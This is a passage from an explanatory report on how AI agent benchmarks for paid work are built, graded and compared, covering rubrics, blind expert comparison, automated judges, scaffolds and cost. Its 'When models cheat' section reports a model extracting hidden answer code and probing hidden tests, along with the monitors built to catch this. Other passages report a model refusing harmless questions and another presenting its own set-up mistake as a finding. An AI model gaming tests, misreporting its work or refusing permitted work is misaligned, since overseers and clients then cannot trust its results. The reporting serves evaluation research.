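The annotations do allow comparisons within the benchmark. GLM-5.2 had the highest average score of the AI models, 17.91 out of 100, followed by Qwen3.7-Plus at 17.51. But Qwen3.7-Plus, which cost about 22 cents per task, came first when Zhou and colleagues weighted tasks by working time or price.

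The human workers scored only 27.79, even though Zhou and colleagues used the best human submission for each task. Of those submissions, 29% scored zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the tasks and to penalties for accidental damage to the files. The workers also had an incentive to work quickly, which may have made them less accurate. The human score is the more useful comparison for a forecaster, because a model that scores 28 would already match these workers.

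### What the conversion leaves out

Engineers use simulations like the one in the mould-flow task to make decisions about the mould and the manufacturing process. An engineer might have to choose the settings, notice that the part would warp and suggest a design change. The task supplies the settings and a template listing every number to report. It tests whether the agent can run the simulation and read the results, which is useful work, but it leaves out the decisions that engineers would use those results to make.

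Most benchmarks of this kind leave out similar parts of the job. The goal is clear from the start and the client never changes it. The agent has no colleague to ask and hands in its work once, without comments on a draft. Even in APEX-Agents, the emails are a record of past conversations, and nobody answers new ones. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their time on the core activities that informed the benchmark's tasks. Much of the rest went on meetings, communication and administration.

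Some of these cuts make a test easier than the job, and others make it harder. A clear goal helps the agent, but a ban on questions hurts it. Allowing only one attempt also makes the test harder, since a client who receives a nearly correct report will usually ask for a correction. The overall effect could raise or lower the score, probably depending on the kind of work.

There is more evidence about unclear instructions than about the other omissions. *GDPval* reports an experiment in which OpenAI shortened the prompts by removing directions to the data, advice on how to approach the problem and detailed formatting instructions, and GPT-5 did worse. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its win rates aren't comparable with the headline results. It also doesn't show how much worse a professional would have done with the same shorter prompts, and some of the loss may be unavoidable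 for anyone who has to guess what the client wants.

The effect of missing information depends on what is missing. *LHAW* (2026) sorts missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context, based on how agents failed at 33 long tasks. Agents that lacked a description of the expected output produced work that fitted one reading of the request but not the user's needs, while agents that lacked context made wrong assumptions.

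*AM-Bench* (2026) compares full instructions with versions in which the goal, a constraint or the context is ambiguous or missing. Missing context did the least harm on average, and ambiguous constraints also did little. But success rates collapsed when a constraint was missing, because agents finished the job in a way that broke the unstated rule. In a task to create a storage bucket, this happened in 49 of the 60 runs with a missing constraint, and none of the 60 succeeded. In another task, all 60 runs without a stated goal obeyed the rules but never completed the work. Agents also used more tokens (the units of text they read and write) under every kind of unclear instruction, but this did not bring success back to the level seen with full instructions.

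Nobody gave the agent the rule it broke, so the bucket result measures the effect of working with incomplete instructions and no one to ask. People might show much of the same effect. APEX-Agents 1.1 is a better test of whether models can cope with incomplete instructions, because the models can find the missing information. Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in the task's world in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Kimi K3's task-level pass rate was 29.7% higher when it searched. The models chose when to search, so the gain may partly reflect other differences between runs, but it suggests that some models fail because they don't look for information they could have used.

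METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses a broader idea of messiness. It rates software and research tasks on 16 factors, such as whether resources are limited and whether the problem is novel, and finds that models do much worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half, and argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are closer to real work. Even the messiest half was fairly tidy. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, whereas writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15.

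The objection matters more for estimating how much real work those models could do than for estimating the rate of progress, because performance followed similar trends on the messier and cleaner tasks. If that continues, a forecast based on clean tasks would predict dates that are too early but get the pace about right. However, the evidence comes from models from early 2025 or before, and all the tasks were much less messy than a research project.

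### Does checkable work flatter AI?

A critic could argue that requiring checkable output favors work that AI is unusually good at. Benchmark builders choose tasks whose results they can check reliably. AI companies can train models on the same sort of task, because a program can check whether the model succeeded. Models would then improve fastest on the work that benchmarks can include, and their scores would be weak evidence of how well they do other work.

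Parts of this argument are hard to dispute. Wang and colleagues also blame the narrow coverage of agent benchmarks partly on a preference for work that is easy to check. In the Snorkel AI talk, Agents' Last Exam's creators say that AI companies gather training data to improve on any benchmark that becomes popular. The selection can also be severe. Nearly two-thirds of the requests collected for OmegaUse-OfficeVal failed the first screening because they lacked a real need, a clear description or a clear deliverable. Zhou and colleagues don't give separate figures for the three reasons, but many ordinary office requests are probably too vague to test.

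APEX-Agents leans towards easily checked answers, even though its worlds are full of slides and reports. In the original version, 422 of the 480 tasks ended in a message, often with a single figure, and only 58 asked the agent to create or edit a file. Agents scored somewhat lower on the file tasks, by 4.9% to 7.2% for the three strongest. The large share of message tasks therefore probably raised the overall scores, but not by much.

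Agents' Last Exam counters that a builder can usually redesign a task that seems impossible to check, using acceptable ranges, lists of constraints and existing works to copy, as with the role-playing game. It also questions the alternative, because AI judges tend to be unreliable on truly subjective questions. Checkable tasks can still be very hard. In the original results, agents on average fully passed fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier. Sun and colleagues had an AI model classify the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, and the most common causes were a wrong strategy (30%) and gaps in specialist knowledge (25%). A clear brief removes neither problem.

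Difficulty is only a partial answer, because AI may still improve fastest on work that is hard but checkable. The best overall pass rate on the public tasks has risen from 24.0% to 38.2%, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page. Several of the other creative tasks, like the copied game, require reproducing something, such as an animation that matches a reference video or a musical score transcribed from a recording. These tasks extend the benchmark to animators' and musicians' work, but they don't test the ability to decide what to make. The critic is therefore wrong to suggest that benchmarks can't cover whole fields, but right about the parts of each job that depend on taste or judgement.

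It is less clear that AI improves only on checkable work. The Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators and accepts open-ended designs, and its top score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in less than a year. That score is still far below the best scores on APEX-Agents, as the critic would expect, but the Remote Labor Index's projects are also longer and come from different fields.

METR made the most direct comparison by scoring agents both with automatic tests and by judging their work as a whole. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents performed substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole. A program can pass its tests and still be one that a colleague would refuse to use. Unless the automatic tests are faulty, a forecaster should expect them to overstate how much of an agent's work an employer would accept.

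## Grading work that has no answer key

An advertisement, a floor plan or a research proposal can be good in many different ways, so nobody can write out the correct answer in advance. Benchmark builders have four main ways to grade such work:

| Method | What the grader receives | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | The output files and a program that tests them, often against a reference | Pass or fail, or the share of checks passed |
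| Rubric | The deliverable and a list of criteria | The share of criteria met |
| Blind comparison | The AI's and a professional's deliverables, without labels | Win, tie or loss |
| Automated judge | The same material a human grader would get | The same kind of verdict, from an AI system |

An automated judge applies the rubric or makes the comparison in place of a person, so it has the weaknesses of whichever method it uses, plus some of its own.

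### Automatic checks

The Center for AI Safety shows several models' attempts at one Remote Labor Index project, an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover that the client supplies. A short program could check whether the advertisement has the right length, file format and soundtrack. It would give the same result every time and cost almost nothing to rerun for each new model. But it couldn't check whether the advertisement explains how the company works or makes viewers trust the brand, which the project also requires.

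Automatic checks work best when what matters in the result is a number, a shape or a piece of running code. Even then, they can reject correct work and accept incomplete work, as SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests did with some repairs. Flawed work may pass more often over time, because a company that trains its models against similar checks rewards any output that passes, correct or not.

### Rubrics and partial credit

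A rubric replaces one hard question, whether the work is good, with many smaller ones. For the tree-care advertisement, these might include whether the pictures match the voiceover, whether every step of the company's process appears and whether the drawing style stays the same throughout. The grader marks whether each criterion is met, and the score is the share met, sometimes weighted by importance.

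A rubric's marks show where the work fell short. They also give credit for incomplete work, which is useful when no model can produce anything acceptable and pass-or-fail grading would give every model zero. But whoever writes the rubric has to foresee what might go wrong, because work loses no marks for a fault the rubric doesn't list. Easy criteria can also outnumber the ones that determine whether the work is usable.

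The Epoch Automation Reports show that work can earn most of the points on a rubric and still not be good enough to accept as is. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, which gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 65%, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. Hong and colleagues consider a task ready to automate only when a model scores 100% on it.

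In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report like that could earn marks for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing clearly, even though one of its main conclusions comes from a set-up mistake. In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

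Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier criteria. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out.

Simple arithmetic gives another reason for caution. Suppose a client accepts work only if it meets all 20 of a task's criteria, and the model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one.

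| Average rubric score | Chance of meeting all 20 criteria |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real criteria are not independent. A model that misreads the brief will fail several at once, so for the same average score, more of its other work will be flawless. Clients also forgive small faults. Both effects would raise the figures in the right-hand column, but the general pattern probably holds. A rubric score can rise a long way while almost none of the work becomes acceptable, and most of the gain in acceptable work then comes with the last few points. A forecaster who expects automation to rise in step with the rubric score would predict too large a rise at first and too small a rise later.

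In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A forecaster can't tell from that result alone whether the models had improved since October, because a model that rose from 65% to 90% would still have failed.

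### Blind comparison by experts

In GDPval's blind comparisons, experts rank the deliverables without a list of criteria and explain their rankings, so they can penalise a fault that nobody anticipated and decide how much it matters. When OpenAI grouped the explanations by theme, it found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions fully, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

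This method takes a lot of expert time. OpenAI collected three deliverables from each model for each of the 220 public tasks and had three experts grade each deliverable, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time work, and the original results cover seven models.

The comparisons were also not completely blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the file names but didn't change the style or content of their work. According to *GDPval*, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. An expert who recognised a model's work might have judged it more harshly or more kindly, and the results don't show which.

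To measure how far experts agree, OpenAI gives each verdict a value: 1 if the expert prefers the AI's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert prefers the professional's. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two experts score 100% if they choose the same winner, 50% if one chooses a winner and the other calls a tie, and 0% if they choose opposite winners. The experts' 71% agreement rate is the average of these scores. Choosing winners by coin toss would average 50%, so the experts were only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is probably legitimate, since experts also judged style and appearance, and two good editors can prefer different layouts.

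Even random disagreement among experts tends to make a strong model look closer to the professionals than it is. Suppose every comparison has one right verdict, with no ties, and each expert misses it 18% of the time. Two experts would then agree about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), which is close to the real figure. A model whose work was better in 90% of comparisons would appear to win only 76% (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18). More comparisons would make the 76% more precise but wouldn't move it closer to 90%. In practice the effect varies by model, because experts agree more about weak models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. GPT-4o won just 12.5% of its comparisons, whereas an 18% error rate would have given it about 18% even if its work was always worse.

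A loss in a comparison also doesn't mean that the work is unusable. OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. In about 29%, the work was bad or catastrophic. In the remaining 48% or so, it was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Epoch had the opposite problem, because work that nobody would have accepted as it stood got a fairly high rubric score.

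Catastrophic cases made up about 3% of the losses. OpenAI's examples include a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud and advice that would cause physical harm. A win rate counts each of these the same as a loss over a slide deck slightly plainer than the professional's. For an employer, a few such mistakes could outweigh many small wins, so a win rate should come with a separate count of serious failures.

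### Automated judges

Because human grading is slow, OpenAI also trained an experimental grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons as the experts. It agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, about five points less often than two experts agreed with each other. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the grader exceeded chance by only about three-quarters as much as the experts did. The 65.7% excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not grade reliably because it had no internet access, could run only Python code and struggled with sounds other than speech.

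The grader also agreed with experts less often when it assessed work by OpenAI's stronger models. *GDPval* connects this to evidence that models often favour their own output. If the grader has this preference, the problem is worse than random disagreement, because the preference biases every comparison in the same direction. Bias and random disagreement can produce the same agreement rate, so the rate can't distinguish them. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

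In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a more direct test, using the Remote Labor Index. The center built a judge from a leading AI agent. The judge opened the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the AI's work.

The Center calibrated the judge on work by four earlier systems: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of that work overall, and the Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. It then used the judge, with that threshold, to grade work by two newer models not used in the calibration. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages and the index's 240 projects.

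| Model | People accepted | Judge accepted | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3 times |

The judge must have accepted at least 28 of GPT-5.5's projects that people had rejected. Other reasonable thresholds made little difference, and the judge still overestimated GPT-5.5 by a factor of roughly 3 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of roughly 2.5.

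The close match on the earlier systems was weak evidence that the judge worked, because adjusting the threshold can make almost any judge accept 3% of the work, even if it's the wrong 3%. The judge failed its first real test, which was on new models.

The judge did rank the models well. Its rank correlation with the human evaluators was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. The Center for AI Safety concludes that an automated grader is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people in measuring absolute ability. However, the judge overstated even relative progress. Opus 4.8's rate was about 2.5 times that of the earlier systems according to the human evaluators and about six times by the judge's scores, so a forecaster who fitted a trend line to the judge's scores would have made it far too steep.

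The Center's explanation is that judging this work properly takes the same skills as doing it. For example, in one architecture project in the index, the client supplies a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements, and wants a floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking image of the bathroom, but it had made the image with an image generator, and its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

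The image alone doesn't show this. A grader has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the geometry, and operating professional software is one of the things today's agents do worst. A grader that can't do this reliably has to rely on the image, which is the strongest part of the submission.

This would also explain why the overestimate appeared only with the newer models. If older models' work looks wrong, a judge that checks only appearances will correctly reject it. As models get better at producing work that looks finished, the same judge will accept more faulty work. But the test doesn't rule out other causes. The Center also had a critic agent review the newer models' work and send it back for revision, and an AI judge may overlook the same faults as an AI critic.

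People could regrade a sample of each new model's work and use those grades to correct the judge's scores. That would cost less than having people grade everything, but it would still require human graders. The correction for one model may not suit the next, since the correction factor differed between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Automated judges are more trustworthy when they can compare a short answer with a known one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark answers to 544 easy questions as right or wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only about 3% of them as possibly correct. The review didn't cover answers marked right, so it could not have caught undeserved passes like those in the Remote Labor Index test, but such passes are less likely when the correct answer is a number or a short list of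 colours.

### One success and dependable success

Humanity's First Exam consists of questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It doesn't test paid work, but it is relevant because Kelly and colleagues measured whether a model that succeeds once will succeed again. Most work benchmarks leave this out of their headline scores.

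They arranged the questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three close variants, made by changing names, reordering clauses or altering the picture, and the correct answer may change too. Every model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the chance that four of those six answers, drawn at random, would all be right. If c is the number of correct answers out of six, the chance is

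(c/6) × ((c − 1)/5) × ((c − 2)/4) × ((c − 3)/3)

The score for a whole family is the product of the results for its four questions, so the model has to give 16 correct answers, four to each question.

Suppose a model answers three versions correctly all six times but gets the fourth right only five times out of six:

| Version | Correct answers | Chance that four drawn answers are all right |
|---|---|---|
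| Original | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Variant A | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Variant B | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Variant C | 5 of 6 | 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 33% |

The model got 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%, but its score for dependable success on this family is 33%. With two wrong answers to variant C, that score would be about 7%.

The real results show the same effect on a smaller scale, because the best models make no mistakes in most families. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On dependable success, which requires all 16 answers to be right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on dependable success. Some of that gap came from Opus 5.5 refusing to answer harmless questions, which lowered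 its score by about 4.4 points.

Raising a model's single-try score to the 16th power underestimates how often it gets a question right on all 16 tries. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this gives 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, but the actual figure was 92.4%. The calculation assumes that mistakes fall at random, but this model was right on nearly every attempt at most questions and wrong on nearly every attempt at a few. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

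Consistent and occasional failures call for different precautions at work. An employer can find a consistent failure by testing the system beforehand, and can then give that part of the job to a person. An occasional failure may not show up in a short trial. Testing is also harder because a model that handles one version of a task may fail a near-copy. Among the 12 best models, most families of four task versions with any mistake had mistakes on just one version.

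Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts was correct, which was 99.3% or higher for each of the top 12 models. This figure has practical value if something can pick out the correct answer, such as a program that runs the tests on a software repair. For an advertisement or a legal memo, a person would have to read all 16 attempts.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions. It includes only questions that at least one model in its test group had got wrong, although 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after question collection ended. The exam also doesn't show that people are more dependable than AI. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, below the best models. The raters had no calculators or other tools. They answered each question only once, so there is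 no human score for getting all 16 answers right.

The models also had no tools and gave each answer in a single reply, so we can't assume the drop would be the same size for agents doing longer work. But Kelly and colleagues cite research on agent benchmarks in which consistency from run to run improved more slowly than accuracy. GDPval's headline results average over three deliverables per task, so a 50% win rate could mean that a model reliably wins half the tasks or that it wins each task half the time.

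If a model produces an acceptable monthly report 95% of the time and its failures are random, the chance that all 12 reports in a year are acceptable is 54%. That may be fine if someone reads each report before it goes out, but an employer would still have to pay for that review. GDPval's experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task.

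## How the test set-up changes the score

A benchmark score measures a model running in a particular scaffold, with particular tools, a time limit and a budget. In the first results from Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in several scaffolds, using the same tasks and scoring programs. Running in OpenClaw, which began as a personal assistant, the model fully passed 20.5% of the public tasks, but it passed only 7.2% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Most measured effects of the set-up are smaller, but several are as large as the gap between two leading models.

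### The Remote Labor Index in July 2026

For its July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety tried to avoid underestimating the models because of a weak set-up. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, both of which developers use every day. The Center also added a computer-use tool, which lets the model take a screenshot, click or type, and take another screenshot to see what happened.

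Each model worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D models, Kdenlive for video and Audacity for sound. It had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor (GPU) for jobs such as rendering, and a high reasoning setting, which makes a model reason longer before it acts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token and would have used up $50 too early on too many projects. The applications the Center names are all free software, so files from a paid program may have caused problems for the agents that the freelancer didn't have.

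The Center also added a worker-critic loop, because agents tend to overrate their own work:

1. A worker agent reads the brief and makes the deliverable.
2. A separate critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client would.
3. The worker revises the deliverable in response to the critic's objections.
4. The two repeat this until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out.

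The critic loop restores some of the revision that most work benchmarks leave out, but the critic has only the brief to show what the client wants, so its feedback to the worker can't cover anything the client left unstated. The Center reports that the loop improves results but doesn't say by how much. Some errors still get through, such as GPT-5.5's malformed bathroom model, which reached the human evaluators.

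### Effort, prompts and repeated attempts

OpenAI measured some of these effects separately in *GDPval* by changing the set-up but not the model. It ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and both did better at higher effort. It also used a general prompt to instruct GPT-5 to check its work for errors, turn its files into images to inspect the layout, avoid unusual characters and keep the text short.

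Before the change, GPT-5 looked at its deliverables in only 15% of cases, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. With the new prompt, it looked in 97% of cases and the squares disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate against professionals rose by five percentage points. Some of GPT-5's earlier losses therefore came from not checking its files, but checking was apparently often not enough, since most PowerPoint files still had glaring errors.

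OpenAI then let the agent fetch material from the web and had GPT-5 attempt each task four times, with another copy of GPT-5 choosing the best attempt. Extra attempts can raise a score a lot. If a model produces acceptable work 30% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one acceptable result in four attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The actual gain is smaller if the model always fails some tasks or the judge picks the wrong attempt, but a best-of-four score still isn't comparable with a score from single attempts.

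GDPval's original ranking compared models in different set-ups. OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's ordinary user interface to include a new file-creation feature, and gave its own models web search, a tool for running code and extra software libraries. This was a reasonable way to show each company's product at its best, but some of Claude Opus 4.1's advantage in formatting and slide layout, where it did especially well, may have come from the file-creation feature.

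### Changing the scaffold

Sun and colleagues compared the effects of changing the scaffold and changing the model. GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 13.2% to 20.4% across three. When they kept the OpenClaw scaffold and changed the model, the pass rate ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%. They conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the scaffold.

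That conclusion depends on the choice of models. The wide range of scores in OpenClaw includes some much weaker models, and the scaffold comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, whose score differed by 13 points between OpenClaw and Codex. Between two leading models, the scaffold can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by six points in OpenClaw but by only 0.3 points in Cursor, a commercial coding tool. A company's own scaffold isn't always the best for its models, since Opus 4.7 got its 13.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

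A more elaborate scaffold does not always help. Sun and colleagues built ALE-Claw, a stripped-down version of OpenClaw with much shorter standing instructions. With GPT-5.5, it passed 23.0% of tasks, one percentage point less than Codex, and ran for about 51 hours in total, compared with 390 for Codex.

The five-hour limit per run made little difference to the average score. Only 3.8% of runs reached it, and these averaged 20.7 points out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest. If the runs that timed out had scored as well as the others, the overall average would have risen by about half a point.

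In February 2026 METR tested whether commercial scaffolds would lengthen its time horizon estimates. METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, several copies of the model suggest actions, other copies rate them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code for Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for GPT-5.

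METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data to see whether any difference could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million also barely changed its time horizon.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the change in what AI could do in practice during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart missed it. METR's comparison is good evidence against the second claim, at least for these two models, but the first could still be true. METR points out that people mostly use these tools interactively and check the agent's work as it goes, whereas METR's tasks allow no human input. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even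 though there was no user. A scaffold could therefore make a developer much more productive without changing the score on a test that the agent takes alone.

### When models cheat

An agent with access to files and a command line may find a way to pass a task without doing it. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

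GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Discarding the attempts in which a model took a shortcut leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might also have been able to do the work without the shortcut. Still, counting them as failures is the most sensible rule for a benchmark of paid work, since a client's project has no hidden answer to find.

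METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes improvements to the automated monitors that look for cheating. Under METR's standard rule, a better monitor would lower the score of a model that cheats, even if the model's behavior didn't change.

### What a score costs

In Agents' Last Exam, Cursor's Composer 2.5 model passed 20.4% of tasks for $87 in total, while Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0% for $2,402. Fable 5 cost nearly 28 times as much and completed only two or three more tasks, but a ranking by pass rate alone would not show the difference in cost. Fable 5 may be worth its price on other work, since it completed almost twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as Opus 4.8.

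The budgets in the Remote Labor Index allow a rough upper limit on what each acceptable project cost. Dividing the maximum spend per project by the automation rate gives:

| Model | Maximum spend per project | Automation rate | Maximum cost per acceptable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.25% | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.33% | $600 |
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | About $950 |

The actual costs were lower because most projects finished within their budget, but these figures don't include the cost of having someone check every deliverable to find the few good ones. The freelancers' projects cost $633 on average, with a median of $200, so a higher automation rate doesn't by itself show that the AI would save a client money.

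These costs may fall quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. The decline was fastest just after a score first became possible, at 75-fold per year, and slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later.

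The 13-fold figure comes from five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, so it may not hold for paid work. Estimates also vary with the benchmark and method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold per year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly, roughly halving each year over 2025 and 2026 after adjusting for model quality. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased their use of tokens faster than tokens got cheaper. The studies probably disagree partly because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu collected prices for 3,208 models across the market. Zhu's result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models, but it moved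 the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points per year, about two-thirds the size of the trend.

If Roodman and Bye's rate did apply to freelance projects, $50 next year would buy work that costs about $650 to produce today. The score under a $50 limit could then rise even if AI could complete only the projects it can already complete today at a higher cost. Clients would benefit, but this is a different kind of progress from completing projects that AI previously couldn't complete at any price. Showing each score with its cost lets a forecaster distinguish between the two.

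### Comparing scores over time

A change of set-up between two measurements looks like progress in the model. Sun and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 and its successor show how much the choice of scaffold can affect a trend:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 7.2% | 24.0% | 16.8 points |
| ALE-Claw | 11.8% | 23.0% | 11.2 points |
| OpenClaw | 20.5% | 21.1% | 0.6 points |

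GPT-5.5 scored far higher than GPT-5.4 in Codex but about the same in OpenClaw, so a forecaster with only one set of results would see either a very large gain or almost none. Comparing GPT-5.4 in Codex with GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw would give an apparent gain of 13.9 points. GPT-5.4 used far fewer tokens in Codex than GPT-5.5 did, so it may have been stopping too early, which a different prompt might have fixed.

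The Remote Labor Index has a break of this kind in July 2026. The previous leader, Opus 4.6, had completed 4.17% of projects in the Claude Cowork scaffold. Opus 4.8 then completed 8.33% in Claude Code with a critic loop, so both the model and the set-up had changed. Running Opus 4.6 in the July set-up would separate the two effects. If it scored 6%, for example, about two percentage points of the gain would come from the set-up and about two from the newer model. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both used the same scaffold and critic loop, but Fable 5 had three times the budget.

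Keeping the old set-up would avoid these breaks but make the scores less useful over time. Employers will use the best tools they can get, so a benchmark that runs new models in an outdated scaffold will understate what AI can do for them. Better scaffolds are also part of AI progress. Any set-up may also favour some models over others. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

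The strongest available set-up is therefore better for estimating how much work AI can do now. To measure a trend, researchers should keep the tasks, grading rules, number of attempts and treatment of cheating the same. When the scaffold, tools, time limit or budget changes, they should rerun at least one older model in the new set-up, and preferably several, because a change can help one model much more than another, as the table above shows. To track changes in the models alone, they can also keep a second series with a fixed scaffold.

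Re-running old models gets harder with time. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, which is good evidence that the change did not create a false trend among those 14 models.

Cost is another obstacle to re-running older models. A run on one task in Agents' Last Exam costs about $3 to $10 and a program does most of the scoring, so re-running one model on all 152 public tasks would cost roughly $450 to $1,500. Re-running a model on the Remote Labor Index could cost up to $12,000 at $50 per project, before paying the human evaluators. If nobody re-runs an older model in the new set-up, a forecaster should treat the first score there as the start of a new series and exclude the jump between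 the old and new series from the estimated growth rate.

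## Measuring difficulty in hours of human work

A score of 24% on Agents' Last Exam depends on how hard that benchmark's tasks are, so it isn't directly comparable to 24% on another benchmark. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to do the task, a unit that isn't tied to any benchmark. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

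### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method needs tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* used 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program could score. They include:

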